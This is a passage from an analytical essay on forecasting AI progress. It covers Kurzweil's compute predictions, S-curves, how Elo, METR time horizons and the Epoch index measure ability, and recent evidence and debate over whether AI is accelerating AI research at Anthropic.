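His forecasts for computing power are easier to check. The 1999 book puts the capacity of a human brain at 20 million billion calculations per second. It predicts that a supercomputer would match this in 2009, that a $4,000 machine would do so in 2019, and that $1,000 would buy the equivalent of 1,000 brains in 2029, all in 1999 dollars.

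The predicted supercomputer arrived three or four years late. The fastest machine of 2009 performed about 1.8 million billion calculations per second, and the leading machines passed 20 million billion between late 2012 and mid-2013.

The forecast for 2019 missed by much more. Adjusted for inflation, its $4,000 was about $6,100 in 2019, enough to buy five of Nvidia's top consumer graphics cards. Together they could do about 70 trillion standard calculations per second, and the forecast was nearly 300 times higher. Even counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use, the cards fell short by a factor of about 35.

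The forecast for 2029 looks unattainable. Reaching it from the level forecast for 2019 would have required a 4,000-fold improvement in ten years, or a doubling every ten months. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of standard calculations per inflation-adjusted dollar on Nvidia's top consumer card doubled about every two and a half years. The 2025 card costs roughly $1,000 in 1999 dollars. It would have to be about 190,000 times as fast to match 1,000 brains, or 6,000 times as fast with the least precise arithmetic it supports.

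Kurzweil correctly predicted that computation would keep getting cheaper at a roughly exponential rate, but he got the rate wrong. Over twenty years, such an error in the doubling time produces a large error in the forecast level. He also expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, but data on consumer hardware since 1999 give little support to that. The estimate of the brain's computing power is itself very uncertain, so whether a machine meets that target does not settle whether it thinks like a person.

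### Modis's objection and stacked S-curves

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis argues that Kurzweil mistook the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis says that growth in a limited environment, whether of a rabbit population or a product's sales, tends to follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and that technology should be no exception. In 2002 Modis collected lists of milestones in the history of the universe, life and civilisation, and fitted both exponential and logistic curves to the pace at which they occurred. According to the logistic curve, the pace of change was then near its peak and would soon start to slow.

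Modis is convincing about the general tendency, but less so about the date of the slowdown. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted to incomplete growth tend to put the turning point close to the present, which is where Modis's curve put it. Lists of milestones are also weak evidence for either side. Historians know far more about recent events, so a list of great turning points easily becomes crowded towards the end, which looks like acceleration.

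Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves, but argues that when one stalls, a new one takes over, so the total can keep growing exponentially. His main example is computing, which moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Extended versions of his chart now cover about 120 years, and their latest points are graphics processors. Computation became cheaper throughout that period, even though no single type of machine could have improved for so long.

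The arithmetic of this reply is sound. Suppose each new technology has a ceiling ten times as high as the last and reaches half of that ceiling ten years after its predecessor reached half of its own. Their combined output then grows tenfold per decade for as long as new technologies keep arriving, even though each technology's own curve flattens.

However, the same construction can produce almost any other curve. If the ceilings still rise tenfold but the gaps between technologies double, from ten years to twenty to forty, the total grows only as a power of time, roughly t^3.3, which is slower than exponential. If the gaps halve instead, from ten years to five to two and a half, infinitely many technologies arrive within twenty years and the total has a finite-time singularity. The shape depends on how soon each successor arrives and how much better it is, and neither can be inferred from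 the S-curves of existing technologies.

An exponential can therefore outlast its current technology if a successor arrives, but stacking S-curves doesn't establish that one will. Computing is a favourable example, chosen because its successors did arrive, and aviation is a less favourable one. Roodman contrasts the half-century that took aeronautics from early aeroplanes to the first Moon landing and the first commercial flights of the Boeing 747 with the half-century since. A forecaster who relies on stacked S-curves for AI needs some reason to think that new methods will keep arriving on time, and the usual reason is that AI itself will help find them.

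### Researchers that can be copied

In October 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues observed in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the predicted doomsday was a month away and world population was still finite, yet hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software. The feedback loop in this hypothesis resembles Kremer's, with AI systems in place of people.

Defenders of the hypothesis can use the failure of the population curve in their argument. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that slowing population growth "cancelled" the singularity because growing wealth no longer produced more people to have ideas, and that AI might restart the process by turning money into researchers. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that growth theory and the fall in birth rates can together explain both ten thousand years of acceleration and the steady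 growth of income per person in leading economies over the past 150 years.

The forum post *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that in the most plausible growth models, new ideas become harder to find, so even steady exponential growth requires an exponentially growing population. The world's population has grown roughly that way, so the absence of accelerating growth since 1880 is consistent with these models. But if extra output once again leads to extra people, the same models allow growth to accelerate. AI workers would count as people for this purpose if they could do the same research.

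AI researchers would also be much quicker to produce. A human researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate, whereas a lab that has trained one capable model can run as many copies as its chips allow. If AI can fully replace human researchers, extra money could turn into extra research labour faster than in Kremer's model.

This makes the case for AI stronger than simply extrapolating the old hyperbola, because it identifies which link broke and what could replace it. But it does not provide an exponent for AI progress. Kremer's p of about 2 and Roodman's 1.55 describe how human societies turned ideas into food, people and goods, not how much an extra AI researcher would improve AI.

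The new link would depend on people's choices as well. Roodman acknowledges that growth models of this kind assume that people reinvest fixed shares of output, even though people change their behaviour when their circumstances change. Birth rates fell even as parents could afford more children than ever. Companies and governments that can afford millions more AI researchers might likewise spend the money on something else, or hold back because they consider the research dangerous.

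## What a capability measure means above the human level

Unlike population and economic output, AI ability has no countable units, so forecasters must construct a scale before they can draw a curve. Their choice of scale matters because the same progress can follow a straight line on one scale and an exponential or an S-curve on another.

### Three curves from the same chess games

In chess, the Elo system gives every player a rating and predicts results from the gap between two ratings. Leaving draws aside, the higher-rated player's odds of winning are 10^(gap/400) to one. A gap of 400 points means ten-to-one odds, or a 91% chance of winning, and a gap of 800 points means a hundred to one. The odds double with about every 120 points.

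As Toby Ord explains, an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the player's strength in the Bradley-Terry model. The odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. Suppose a chess program starts 400 points below a certain grandmaster and gains 50 points a year.

| Year | Elo gap | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9.1% |
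| 8 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 24 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 32 | +1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The Elo gap rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the chance of winning follows a logistic curve exactly. The logistic curve's inflection point comes in year 8, when the program matches the grandmaster. A plot of the win rate alone would show progress slowing once the program reached human level, purely because of the scale.

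Before asking which growth curve is right, we need to know what kind of scale ability has. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares the problem to measuring temperature. On the Celsius scale, each degree is the same amount of warming, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. The Kelvin scale has a true zero, so ratios make sense too. A claim that AI progress is speeding up requires at least a scale with equal steps, and a claim about percentage growth also requires a true zero. Lewis argues that existing measures of general ability have neither. We can usually use them to determine which of two systems is better, but not by how much.

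Chess comes closer than most fields to having a clear measure of ability, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. Even so, the measure is hard to interpret at the top. The best programs never lose to a human, so their odds of winning a decisive game are infinite, yet few people would call them infinitely better at chess. Lewis attributes their record partly to moves no human would find, but more to their avoiding the clear mistakes that lose games.

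### Has intelligence grown only linearly?

Chess ratings are part of David Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing resources behind it. His main evidence is a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, which covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, the computing power used grew exponentially over time, while performance improved only linearly.

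Thorstad also argues from hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware capacity, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in those fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. But if intelligence grows more slowly than hardware, it can grow exponentially only if hardware grows super-exponentially. He also expects the objection that game ratings and forecast scores are poor proxies for intelligence, and invites defenders of the intelligence explosion to name a better measure that does grow exponentially.

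Ord criticizes claims of this kind, though he doesn't single out Thorstad. Researchers who report that chess programs improve only linearly could just as well report exponential improvement in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Since nobody has shown that either scale is the natural one, linear growth in Elo points is weak evidence that intelligence has grown linearly.

This answers the claim that gains have been "at best" linear, at least for chess and Go, but it does not show that the gains have kept up with the inputs. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 Elo points, strength on the Bradley-Terry scale rises by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. Exponential growth in computing power then produces exponential growth in strength at half the rate. If the same increase added 400 points, strength would grow in proportion to computing power. Whether returns are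 diminishing therefore depends on both the scale used to measure strength and how many Elo points each tenfold increase adds.

Since Thorstad wrote, METR's time horizon has provided a measure that grows exponentially, although whether it measures intelligence is debatable. His demand for a definition still seems right, because anyone who describes a machine as a thousand times more intelligent than a person should explain what the number means.

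The same goes for Chalmers's example of machines that each build a successor 10% more intelligent. A rise from 2,000 to 2,200 Elo points is a 10% gain in rating, but it more than triples the odds of winning. "10% more intelligent" therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

### What survives a change of scale

The shape of a growth curve depends on the scale used to measure ability. Suppose A is one measure of ability and B is its natural logarithm. B then rises at a speed equal to A's percentage growth rate. If A grows exponentially, that rate is constant and B rises in a straight line. If A grows doubly exponentially, B grows exponentially. Two forecasters looking at the same systems can therefore disagree about whether progress is super-exponential because one uses A and the other uses B.

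A finite-time singularity, by contrast, remains on a logarithmic scale. If A passes every bound before some date, its logarithm does too, so Ord concludes that both become infinite on the same date. For example, the earlier hyperbola with p = 1.2 and its logarithm both become infinite after about 7.1 years. The logarithm is 6 after five years, 19.6 after seven, and only 39 a day before the end, when A has reached about 120 quadrillion.

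That result is of limited help with real data, since nobody can observe a quantity passing every bound. It also applies only to pairs of measures that must grow without limit together. The chance of winning at chess can't exceed 100%, so if the odds of winning became infinite on some date, the chance would just reach 100%. Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. The equations for a black hole appeared to break down at its edge, and physicists took decades to establish that their choice of coordinates caused the problem.

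### How METR builds the time horizon

METR introduced its time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) to express AI ability in a unit that people understand. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) describes version 1.1, which uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

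METR first pays software engineers to attempt the tasks and times them, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as the task's length. For 29% of the tasks, it had no usable timing and relied on an expert's estimate. Each AI system then attempts the tasks several times, and how long it takes does not matter.

Finally, METR fits a curve for each system that relates its chance of success to the length of the task in human time, t:

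log(odds of success) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the system's ability, and β determines how quickly its odds of success fall as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which those odds are even. Suppose a system has a horizon of 64 minutes and its odds halve whenever the task doubles in length (β = 0.69). It completes 67% of 32-minute tasks and 33% of 128-minute tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of 16 minutes or less.

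This has the same form as the Elo formula, with the task as the opponent and the logarithm of its length as the opponent's rating. Horizons that grow exponentially therefore form a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Lewis argues that hours are the wrong scale for ability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. If ability were proportional to hours, that update would have been a bigger advance than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Hours may still matter to someone who wants to know how long a job they can give an AI.

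Equal steps in the logarithm of human time aren't equal steps in difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with this logarithm, and their model predicted held-out results better. They found that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

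Errors in the human timings affect the estimated time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. It could still be wrong if METR's stronger engineers tended to get the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

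### An infinite horizon without infinite ability

Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures, which engineers use to describe how long a machine runs before it breaks down. A machine that never breaks down has an infinite mean time between failures, but it may not be very powerful.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. It completes a task of t hours with probability 0.9^t, which gives a 50% horizon of 6.6 hours. If the hourly error rate falls by two percentage points a year, the horizon rises to 8.3 hours after one year, then to 11, 17 and 34 hours over the next three years. After five years the error rate is zero and the horizon is infinite.

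The horizon in this example is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so it closely follows a hyperbola with p = 2. A forecaster who saw only the horizons would find accelerating growth towards a singularity, even though the error rate is falling to zero in a straight line. Real systems may never become perfectly reliable, but nothing physically impossible would have to happen in this example on the date the horizon becomes infinite.

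Such a system would be extremely useful, but Ord points out that it might still lack abilities the tasks do not test, such as creativity or learning from few examples. Other systems could solve much harder problems of the same kind with less computing power. An infinite horizon would also do little by itself to make the feedback loop run infinitely fast, since the horizon measures how long a task the AI can complete, not how quickly the AI completes it.

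### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one number. A single benchmark is useful only over a limited range, because weak models score near zero on it and strong ones near 100%. The index joins these ranges together by assuming that every score depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

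score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Each benchmark has its own slope α, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. Epoch fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to match the table of scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

One point on the index does not correspond to a fixed amount of work, speed or knowledge. If a model that scores 50% on two benchmarks gains ten points on the index, its score rises to 73% on the benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per point and to 88% on the one with a slope of 0.2. The zero and the size of a point are conventions. Lewis notes that Epoch first gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then 150 after changing the scale.

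Changing the formula could alter the shape of a trend, though changing those conventions would not. The formula treats a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 50% to 73%. Lewis observes that other S-shaped formulas can fit benchmark scores just as well, and they would space the models differently. The formula also assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same basic shape. Without that assumption, Epoch couldn't tell whether models had improved faster or newer benchmarks separated them more sharply.

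The index has risen roughly in a straight line, while time horizons have risen exponentially. Lewis regards these as essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes. If so, neither chart can show whether AI ability in general is growing linearly or exponentially. Both can still support narrower forecasts, such as which benchmarks a model will pass or the length of the programming tasks it will complete.

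### When the tests and the testers run out

Measurement becomes even harder as AI surpasses the people it is compared with. A fixed test can't distinguish well between models that pass nearly every task. If one model fails four of 228 tasks and another fails two, the second has about twice the odds of success, but two faulty scoring programs could explain the whole difference.

METR's suite already has too few long tasks to measure the latest models precisely. When METR revised it in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer, and METR (2026) acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of the tasks overall. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

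Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to time. Four attempts at a year-long task would take four years of skilled labour, and the models being tested would be long out of date by the time the results came in. Tasks beyond the ability of the best humans have no successful human attempts to time. When every human fails at a task, METR has to estimate its length instead, and it is hard to say what that estimate means if no person could finish the task.

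In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. They concluded that these abilities are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure".

Ability above the human level is hard to measure largely because some work has no checkable answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two open-ended tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Human experts could still judge these results because they were better at the work. If models overtake them, experts will find it harder to tell an excellent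 evaluation from one that only looks excellent.

It is also unclear what a given horizon means for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. For the same models and an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear answers and that real work is much messier.

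The comparison has weaknesses. Naam did not have METR measurements for all the models and inferred horizons from their scores on the Epoch index. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a system would have to complete 94% of the others to reach an 80% success rate, and if more than 20% were impossible, no system could reach it. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to read a benchmark horizon of a month as the ability to replace an employee for a month.

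### Measures that do not need a human yardstick

Open problems are one way to measure ability beyond the best humans, because mathematicians can check a proof that none of them was able to find. But a count of solved problems makes a poor vertical axis for a growth curve. Problems vary widely in difficulty, and how long one has been open partly reflects how few people worked on it. The count also depends on how many problems a lab attempts and how much it spends. It could slow down once the easier problems are solved, even if the systems keep improving.

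Head-to-head contests have no ceiling at the human level. If one program has ten-to-one odds of beating the world champion and a second has ten-to-one odds of beating the first, the Elo system gives the second hundred-to-one odds of beating the champion, even if the two have never played. But contests can stop distinguishing between very strong players. The best chess programs would draw almost every game from the normal starting position, so organisers have them begin from unbalanced positions. Lewis also notes that a model that beats another at competitive programming 99.9% of the time isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming. Most useful work is not a contest, and for work such as research, someone has to decide which side won.

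The computing power needed per task remains informative after a test has saturated. If two systems both score 100% and one needs a tenth of the computing power, it is ten times as efficient. Prices in dollars are less reliable because they also reflect chip prices and profit margins. Efficiency is undefined, however, for tasks that a system cannot do with any amount of computing power. Many models of AI-driven research use computational efficiency as their capability measure because efficiency ratios have a clear meaning at any level of ability. Ord notes that the explosive growth in these models is in the supply of AI labour, and having more human-level researchers is not the same as having more intelligent ones.

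## Whether recent data show AI progress accelerating

A measure can show whether progress has sped up even if it has no natural scale. Two signs of acceleration have now appeared: the doubling time for the time horizon has shortened, and the slope of the Epoch Capabilities Index has steepened. It is much harder to tell which curve progress is following, and forecasts for the next few years depend on that.

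### The doubling time of the time horizon

METR's first paper on the time horizon, in March 2025, reported a doubling time of about seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. Later estimates are shorter. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the tenfold annual growth reported in *METR Time Horizons* implied a doubling every 3.6 months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues also estimated about 3.6 months, using longer and harder tasks.

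Some of the drop in doubling time from 210 days to about 110 came from the choice of tasks, so not all of it shows acceleration. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, partly because METR's revised suite gave a faster trend than the old one and partly because new models had kept up the faster growth seen since 2024.

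The two estimates from 2026 are also nearly the same. If doubling times had been shrinking steadily, they should have shortened further over the roughly three doublings between January and November. They may have done so without it showing in the published figures, because a trend fitted to a few years of models responds slowly to the newest ones. The figures also don't show the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027.

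Single measurements are noisy enough to mislead experienced forecasters. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest measured horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. Within two months, a new model had scored about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too low. In November, Kinniment and colleagues estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models. The comparison is rough because the new tasks are harder, but her January forecast now looks far better than it did in March.

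### AI 2027 and its shrinking doubling times

An influential timelines forecast by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and colleagues gave a lot of weight to the idea that doubling times would keep shrinking. It was the basis for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. One of the forecast's methods estimated when METR's time horizon would be long enough for an AI to replace a leading company's best programmers. In the faster version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which makes the curve a hyperbola with a growth exponent p of about 1.15.

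Their main reason was that moving from one-day tasks to two-day tasks may require more new abilities than moving from one-year tasks to two-year tasks, because a worker who can plan, keep notes and recover from mistakes for a year can probably do so for two. Defenders of the assumption also argue that if AI eventually completes every task that people can, however long, its horizon will be infinite, which exponential growth never reaches. The data available in early 2025 also gave the assumption some support, since horizons had recently been growing faster than over the whole period since 2019.

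The argument from the end point shows that the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially, but not that such growth has begun or that 10% per doubling is the right figure.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal made this kind of objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, arguing that the general case for a speed-up did not justify this particular curve, and that the curve largely determined the answer. The arithmetic supports this. If the next doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the remaining doublings together take 45 months, whatever the horizon is today. The horizon reaches 10,000 hours after 34 months if it starts at one hour, and only eight months later if it starts at one second. With a constant doubling time, the lower starting point would add 53 months.

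Titotal also objected that the curve fits the past badly. If doublings get shorter in the future, they must have been longer in the past. The horizon grew from about two seconds for GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to about an hour for the best models of early 2025. The curve implies that this increase should have taken about eight years, but it took six.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model, but still considered super-exponential growth plausible enough to deserve substantial weight. The team has since criticized the method more openly. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) call it serviceable but say it has "huge weaknesses". They do not know what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They add that people disagree strongly about how super-exponential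 the trend should be, which can lead to vastly different predictions. The team now prefers to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The horizons measured since the forecast don't establish whether progress is accelerating. A horizon of one hour in March 2025 would grow to 22 hours by November 2026 if it doubled every 4.5 months. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 47 hours by then and become infinite in December 2028. The measured horizon of up to 27 hours is closer to the constant-rate projection. But the two projections differ by only about one doubling, and the confidence interval for a leading model in early 2026 spanned more than three.

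Progress has been somewhat slower than the wider AI 2027 scenario predicted. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate Lifland and Kokotajlo had raised to about 75% by July. At 65%, the move from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 rather than happening within 2027. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further, before counting any help from AI. Their forecasts changed again in November, after METR published a study of one company's progress.

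### Inside Anthropic

Public scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already begun to exceed the earlier trend. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gap equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record later that month.

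Public scores leave out unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

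METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

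Statistical noise in the scores is unlikely to explain the change, since even the bottom of the interval is well above 1. The choice of analysis matters more. Under other reasonable choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make some of the apparent acceleration an artefact, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

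Including unreleased models also changes the shape of the curve. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks these models rule out the view that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace, which one could argue from the public models alone. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9.

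Faster progress is evidence of a feedback loop only if AI caused it. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. If 80% of the extra speed comes from AI, then AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

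Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not have settled the question.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the same report contained a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators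 that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### A faster line or a rising curve

If METR is right, progress at Anthropic accelerated, but a year of data is little evidence of whether it will keep accelerating. Suppose an index had been rising by 14 points a year and then gained 26.6 points in the following year, 1.9 times as many. Its speed may have jumped to 26.6 points a year at the start of that year and stayed there, or it may have risen steadily from 14 points a year at the start to 39.2 at the end.

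The steady line and the rising curve are never more than about three points apart during the year, less than the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and the previous record. Over the next year, the steady line gains another 26.6 points, while the rising curve gains 51.8 if it keeps accelerating in the same way. A forecaster choosing between them in October 2026 would have had to rely mainly on an explanation of what was driving the speed-up.

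Totals can also accelerate without any of their parts doing so. The 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* applies this to the revenue of leading AI companies. Their combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over that period, OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved towards Anthropic's, without either company needing to speed up. This effect ends once one company makes up nearly all of the total. A record of the best AI models can accelerate in the same way if a company on a steeper trend overtakes the others.

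### Cotra's route to superintelligence within a year

The day after METR's assessment came out, Ajeya Cotra published the best-known argument that the acceleration would continue, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR but had not worked on the assessment or seen the unredacted version. She begins by arguing that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

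Cotra first splits the growth in effective compute into better algorithms and more training compute. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate, better algorithms must account for all of the extra progress. If algorithms used to provide half of the growth, they would have to improve three times as fast to double the total growth rate. If they used to provide two thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's figure, Cotra settles on two to three times.

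Cotra then estimates how much extra research labour this would take, given that researchers also need compute for experiments. She uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of compute. If compute stays on trend, making algorithms improve two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour.

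The last adjustment is for ideas becoming harder to find. When research moves faster, researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster research, the boost must now be about tenfold, though she says that substantially more or less is plausible. Anthropic's staff had informally reported a boost of about twelvefold. Cotra describes a tenfold boost as if every researcher lived through ten working days for each day that passed. She stresses that this is far more useful than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because people in a large team get in each other's way.

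The argument so far estimates what has already happened. The extrapolation comes from assuming that the boost compounds from one generation of AI to the next, which Cotra considers a reasonable default expectation. Under that assumption, she says, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence within a year.

A simplified calculation, cruder than Cotra's, shows how the timescale can become so short. An "old year" here is the amount of progress that used to take a year. Anthropic has just made about two old years of progress in twelve months. If the pace doubles with every further two old years of progress, the next two take six months, the two after that take three months, and so on, so progress becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the pace instead rises from twice the old rate to three times, then four times, and so on, with each two old years of progress, the coming year brings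 about 3.3 old years of progress, and no singularity ever occurs. If the pace stays at twice the old rate, the coming year brings two. The single doubling of the pace in the past year is compatible with all three scenarios.

### How other forecasters responded

Many forecasters changed their predictions substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, even though most quantitative measures had been running behind it. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress, roughly meaning that a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than on the world's best human team without AI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI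 development* (2026), he now expects it by 2030 and cites METR's assessment as evidence.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but changed position two weeks later. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute as the main explanation, but not faster growth in compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. Cotra's estimate of the boost to labour assumes that experimental compute did not grow faster than usual, so the estimate would be too high if it did.

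Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports of a twelvefold boost, which came from informal polls that employees answered with emoji. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic would be better off losing 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times, which would accelerate overall progress by 10 to 12%.

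The OpenAI survey probably understates the total effect of AI, because it compares the newest models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, rather than with working without AI. It also covers a different company. But a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than a request for a multiplier, and differences between the two companies can't alone explain the gap between 1.3 and 12. Cotra's calculation requires a figure close to the upper end.

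Tadepalli also objects that even if AI soon automates AI research, superintelligence in every field may require data that a lab cannot collect quickly, such as data on work outside AI. METR studied progress on well-specified tasks at an AI company, so its findings have little bearing on the step from automated AI research to superintelligence. Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task by the end of 2027, and they disagree with Tadepalli mostly about whether that step will be quick.

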